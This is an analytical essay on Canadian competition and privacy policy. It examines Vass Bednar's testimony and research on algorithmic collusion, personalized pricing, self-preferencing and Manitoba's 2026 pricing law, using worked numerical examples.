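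In 2024 she had wanted to avoid onerous audits, but now she complained that the digital chapter of CUSMA, Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, prevented Canada from auditing algorithms. These positions are compatible because a government can inspect an important algorithm without making every company pay for an audit. But she overstated the obstacle. CUSMA prevents Canada from demanding access to the source code of American or Mexican software as a condition of selling it, but allows regulators to demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. A register could therefore conflict with CUSMA if companies had to hand over their code to get on it, while a targeted audit of a registered system probably would not.

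When Michael Cooper, another Conservative, suggested that Bill C-27 had arguably been more restrictive than the European Union's AI law, Bednar did not assess the bill. She said only that other countries' models could be instructive and that "regulatory harmonization" had become a way to signal deregulation. She had not raised that concern in 2024, when she told INDU to expect more harmonization of privacy policy.

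The government has since moved towards separate laws for separate problems, as she suggested, though there is no evidence that she influenced this change. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains that the 2026 national strategy favoured targeted legislation over a standalone AI law. One result is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would impose safety duties on chatbot services as well as social media platforms.

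## Why did she connect the bill to competition and pricing?

Bednar thought that privacy, AI and competition problems made one another worse. Firms with a lot of data can use it to gain market power, and firms with market power can collect more data. She saw the Competition Act, the federal law on price-fixing, abuse of market power and misleading advertising, as a tool that could work alongside Bill C-27. The bill itself would not have changed the substance of competition law, since its full title lists only three new acts and "consequential and related amendments".

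She gave little of this reasoning in her testimony. She cited a US Federal Trade Commission event from the week before, where a speaker described a few powerful firms and a business model built on constant surveillance of consumers. According to the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, she said Canadian policy people should be more honest about "connecting these dots", and that the law should not enshrine that business model. She had explained the connection at much greater length two years earlier.

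### The 2022 study

Five months before the government introduced the bill, *Study of Competition Issues in Data-Driven Markets in Canada* (Bednar, Qarri and Shaban, January 2022) examined how firms use data to gain and keep market power. ISED commissioned the study, and Bednar wrote it with Ana Qarri, a recent law graduate, and Robin Shaban, an economist who had worked at the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Competition Act.

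They chose nine practices, including app stores' control over payments, copying successful products, algorithmic pricing and buying start-ups to remove them as rivals. For each, they asked what harm it did, what would have to be true for the Bureau to bring a case, and whether another law would work better. They relied on legislation, past cases, academic work and press reports, so the study is better evidence of gaps in the law than of how common the practices were in Canada.

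Online marketplaces show how the problems connect. A marketplace can see what shoppers search for and leave in their carts, including products from independent sellers. It can copy a popular product and put its own version at the top of the search results. The extra sales give it more data that the independent sellers cannot see.

Bednar and her co-authors considered strong privacy law a precondition for healthy competition in such markets. They also gave an example of the two goals conflicting. In 2020, Apple decided to make apps ask users' permission before tracking them across other apps. The rule improved privacy, but it hurt apps that depended on targeted advertising and did not apply to Apple's own apps.

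They mainly criticized Canadian law for judging conduct by its measurable effects on things like price, quality and innovation, which are hard to prove in fast-changing markets. For example, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Canada's Competition Bureau had looked into similar conduct and found too little evidence of harm to competition, though they acknowledged that the facts may have differed between Canada and Europe. They wanted Canada to rely more on rules against certain kinds of behaviour, while accepting that such rules might prohibit some harmless conduct.

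Bednar and colleagues also recommended that:

- the Bureau have more than three years to challenge an abuse of market power after it ends;
- merger reviews consider the value of data and the effects on workers;
- firms disclose personalized pricing and explain it to customers, who could opt out and get the lowest price;
- platforms label results that favour their own products and let users turn this off;
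- policy-makers consider registers of private firms' algorithms;
- provinces do more through consumer and labour law.

The last two resemble her later suggestions to INDU that companies register new AI systems and that Canada welcome provincial AI frameworks.

Parliament had changed some of the law by the time she testified. Agreements between employers to fix wages, which the study recommended criminalizing, became a crime in June 2023. Since December 2023, the Competition Tribunal has been able to prohibit a dominant firm's conduct on proof of anti-competitive intent or harmful effects, rather than both.

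### How software can collude without an agreement

Bednar told INDU that competition law might soon consider algorithmic collusion. Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member, asked her what it was and whether it was already happening. She described pricing and bidding systems that interact with one another, and said Walmart and other companies increasingly used software to negotiate with other software. She asked whether this was unacceptable collusion or just more efficient negotiation, but did not answer the question or say how common collusion was. Since this was not her main area, she offered to let the other witnesses respond.

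Sometimes the software only carries out an ordinary price-fixing agreement. The 2022 study describes a 2015 American case in which online poster sellers agreed to coordinate their prices and used algorithms to do it. Section 45 of the Competition Act, which makes such agreements a crime, could cover a similar case in Canada.

Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, is harder to deal with. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6 a unit. Buyers make 100 purchases a round, choosing the cheaper seller or splitting evenly if the prices are the same. At $10, each seller makes 50 sales and earns $200. If one cuts its price to $9, it makes all 100 sales and earns $300, but then its rival responds and both prices fall to $7. From then on, each earns $50 a round.

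| | Profit from staying at $10 | Profit from cutting to $9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Round 1 | $200 | $300 |
| Round 2 | $200 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$400** | **$350** |

A program that tries different prices and records the profits can learn that price cuts don't raise its profits. If both sellers use such programs, the price can stay at $10 even though nobody designed either one to cooperate. Buyers then pay $300 more each round than they would at $7. There may be no message or meeting for an investigator to find, and no agreement to prosecute under section 45.

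This depends on how quickly the rival responds. If the rival took two rounds to notice the cut, the seller that cut its price would earn $600 in that time instead of $400. Software that checks prices every few minutes removes most of this advantage.

The number of sellers matters too. With ten sellers at $10, each would make 10 sales and earn $40 a round. One that cut its price to $9 would still earn $300 in the first round, then $10 a round once all prices fell to $7. Staying at $10 would earn more in total only after ten rounds. Bednar and her co-authors therefore saw merger control as the main defence against tacit collusion, since it is easier to stop a market from shrinking to two sellers than to prove afterwards that they colluded.

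Competing firms may also buy their software from the same supplier. The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) explains that the supplier could pool the firms' data and recommend prices that maximize their combined profit, even if the firms never communicate. Investigators would then at least have contracts and shared data to examine.

The 2022 study found no examples of tacit collusion by algorithm. This is weak evidence that such collusion does not happen, since it is hard to detect and the law gives authorities little reason to bring a case. The Bureau cites research showing that AI could learn to coordinate prices without human instruction, but that research does not show how often this happens in Canadian markets.

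AIDA probably would not have closed the gap. Even the amended list of high-impact uses covered the cost of services to particular individuals, not a price that everyone pays. When Gaheer asked whether collusion by AI would leave a trail of evidence, Clement replied that companies' use of algorithms was "all hidden and proprietary". An audit could show what a program was designed to do and how it responded to price cuts, but a court would still need a law that prohibited the result.

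### Personalized pricing and self-preferencing

In the collusion example, every buyer pays $10. Personalized pricing means charging customers different prices for the same thing based on data about them, and a firm can do it alone. It differs from dynamic pricing, which responds to market conditions, as when a ride costs more on a rainy night. The two are hard to separate in practice because a program can use data about both the customer and the market.

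Personalized pricing can help some customers. Suppose a seller with costs of $6 a unit has two customers, one willing to pay up to $12 and the other up to $8. If it has to charge a single price, it earns most at $12, and the second customer buys nothing. With personalized prices, it can charge the first customer $12 and the second $8, so the second can buy and the first pays no more.

If the second customer would pay $10 instead, the best single price is $10, and both customers buy. Personalized pricing would then only raise the first customer's price to $12. The practice can therefore let more people buy or just charge existing customers more, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening.

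The 2022 study recognized both possibilities. It concluded that competition law was poorly suited to the fairness problem, because a firm can charge unfair personalized prices without excluding rivals. It favoured consumer protection, including disclosure and a right to opt out. Bednar made a similar point to INDU, saying she wanted people to see prices "that aren't tailored to you", or at least to know when prices were personalized.

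Self-preferencing means that a platform gives its own products better placement than its competitors' products, regardless of price or quality. The study cites an investigation by The Markup, an American news outlet, which looked at the first result in Amazon searches. Amazon had sold that spot to advertisers in 60 percent of cases. In half of the remaining cases, Amazon gave it to its own brands or brands exclusive to the site, although these brands made up only 6 percent of the products in the sample.

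The scholars Niblett and Sokol had argued that self-preferencing was generally efficient and that the Competition Act already covered the harmful cases. Bednar and her co-authors replied that much of Niblett and Sokol's evidence was about the benefits of store brands. A store can sell a cheap brand of its own, and so put pressure on a dominant national brand, without rigging the search results. This reply is fair, but it does not show that every case of self-preferencing harms competition.

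### Regulatory lag, capture and productivity

Bednar warned INDU about "regulatory lag", the period in which businesses adopt new practices before the law is clear about them. She said that once it is normal for algorithms to set prices or negotiate with suppliers, the state has less legitimacy to object. A retailer that has built its business around personalized prices will also have more to lose from a ban than one that is still testing them.

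Ryan Williams asked Bednar whether adding general-purpose AI to the bill would make Canada uncompetitive. He also mentioned an earlier witness, Todd Bailey, who had said that established businesses sought regulation that suited their own products and kept out competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

She said capture was always a concern if the government was "overlistening to certain actors", but she liked to believe that everyone came forward in the best possible spirit. Her answer did not really address Bailey's point, since a company can sincerely support a rule that happens to protect it. Clement's count of the department's meetings, which were mostly with business, was more useful evidence of who the government was listening to.

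Bednar doubted that other firms could compete with the largest firms' claim to anything on the public web. But smaller firms can collect public web pages too, so the large firms' advantage may have more to do with the cost of using the data. Clement told INDU that only three or four companies had the money and technical means to develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Limits on web data could even help those companies if they had already collected what they needed.

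Bednar's last worry in her opening remarks was that Canada's "productivity crisis" would discourage regulation of any kind. She called the danger of regulation to innovation a "phantom or zombie risk" and said that smart regulation "clarifies markets and levels the playing field".

Her second point has some support from Papernot, who said the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors wanted clearer rules. But he also said they did not want to be drawn to other countries that offered more clarity, so that risk is at least partly real. Clear rules can encourage investment, but AIDA left so much to later regulations that companies had reason to worry they would get vague or expensive rules, which can discourage it.

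### Her later writing on pricing

In *Everything Costs More Because the Algorithm Says So*, a winter 2025–26 article in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, Bednar treated personalized pricing as central to the cost-of-living debate. She argued that tariffs and inflation were distracting people from software that estimates how much each customer will pay. This software no longer has to be custom-built, and she named several Canadian companies that sell pricing tools, including Shopify and Daisy Intelligence.

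She was especially worried about people with little money or time. If an app can infer when someone gets paid and that they rarely shop around, it can charge them more. She acknowledged that algorithms could also offer discounts to price-sensitive shoppers, but gave this much less attention than it received in the 2022 study.

Her evidence that companies can personalize prices is stronger than her evidence of how often they do. "At least, that's what we think is happening," she wrote, and she blamed the uncertainty on companies' secrecy. Her best example was Instacart, a grocery delivery company, which had shown American shoppers different prices for the same items at the same time. But a company could do that by assigning prices at random, without using personal data. None of her examples shows how much personalized pricing has added to a typical household's bills, so her claim that pricing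 systems are "fast becoming the real cost of living" goes too far.

The Instacart case also complicates her earlier warning about lag, because the company promised to end its experiments after a public backlash, before the practice had become normal. But the backlash came only after advocacy groups discovered the experiments, which supports her main proposal, to make companies tell customers when a price is personalized. She also wanted privacy law to cut off the data that personalized pricing depends on.

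### The Competition Bureau's consultation

The Bureau consulted the public on algorithmic pricing from 10 June to 4 August 2025. It reported in its discussion paper that more than 60 companies in Canada offered services that claimed to optimize prices. The Bureau had counted suppliers, although Hudes (2026), in *Competition Bureau hears of affordability, privacy concerns over algorithmic pricing*, described them as users of such systems. The discussion paper does not estimate how many businesses use the suppliers' software, and that number could be much larger.

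On 22 January 2026, the Competition Bureau (2026) published a summary of the more than 100 submissions it had received. Respondents said that algorithmic pricing could make markets more efficient but also lead to anti-competitive behaviour, and that a lack of transparency about data could harm consumers and workers. They also wanted regulation that did not stifle innovation. The Bureau announced no new rules or cases with the summary and said it would continue to study the issue.

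In April, a senator raised "collusion without communication" in the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) and warned of possible gaps in competition law. The federal government has so far concentrated on personalized pricing. *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bill C-36 would restrict the practice. But The Canadian Press reported in June 2026 that the restrictions would probably not apply until 2028 at the earliest, and that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted to be "super careful".

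Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, may act sooner. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner calls for transparency on surveillance pricing* that on 23 November he promised formal guidance on how the current privacy law applies to surveillance pricing. He also said companies should warn people when targeting them with such prices, much as Bednar had proposed.

### Manitoba's law

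Bednar noted in her article that no Canadian legislature had a bill on these practices yet, though Manitoba was looking at grocery prices. Manitoba introduced Bill 49, *The Business Practices Amendment Act*, in March 2026, and it received royal assent on 1 June (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba, 2026). It takes effect only when the province proclaims it, and no proclamation date is known.

The act makes it an unfair business practice for an online retailer or distributor to use personalized algorithmic pricing to raise the price of goods. It also prohibits shops with electronic shelf labels from using such pricing to charge a customer more at the checkout than the label shows. The definition covers prices based on data such as purchase history, income, payday or location, even if the customer agreed to the data collection.

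Torys' *Manitoba introduces algorithmic pricing and public sector AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a ban on personalized pricing without consent, but the act is less clear. Its new ban on raising online prices does not mention consent. The act defines consent to a higher price only for another clause, where the seller must prominently explain the reason and the customer must take a clear action to accept it.

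A seller might try to avoid the ban by setting a regular price of $12 and offering $4 off to everyone except the customers it expects to pay in full. Another clause would probably stop this, because it prohibits taking advantage of someone by using personalized pricing to charge them more than others. A corporation could be fined up to $300,000 for a first offence (Reevely, 2026, *Manitoba plans to outlaw charging consumers different prices for the same goods*) and up to $1 million for repeat offences, according to Torys.

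The new pricing rules apply to goods, so they would probably not cover hotel rooms or taxi rides. They would not affect the two sellers in the collusion example either, since both charge every customer $10.

### The case against early rules

Pricing software can lower costs. According to the Competition Bureau's discussion paper, it can help businesses respond to changes in supply and demand and manage their stock. A grocer could use it to mark down food that is about to spoil, for example, and so throw less away. New firms can also use it to find customers who might leave an established competitor and offer them a better price. But established firms can use the same method to keep those customers while charging more to people who are unlikely to leave.

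A broad ban could therefore do harm. If the seller in the earlier example had to charge everyone the same price, it would choose $12, and the customer who could pay only $8 would go without. Manitoba's law reduces this risk by targeting price increases, but a cautious retailer might still withdraw personalized discounts to avoid being accused of overcharging everyone else.

Canadian Grocer's *Manitoba bill targets technology that could alter grocery prices for some shoppers* (2026) reported that the province acted even though nobody had seen the practice there. Bednar's argument about lag supports acting that early, before businesses depend on the practice, but lawmakers then have to guess which uses will be harmful.

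Disclosure is a safer first step than a ban for personalized pricing. It would do much less harm if the practice turned out to be rare or mostly beneficial, and it would help regulators find out whether it is. Disclosure would do little about collusion, since buyers can already see that both sellers charge $10. It could even make collusion easier if companies had to publish how their pricing software works, because competitors could then predict one another's responses. Letting the Competition Bureau inspect the software confidentially would be a better way to address collusion.
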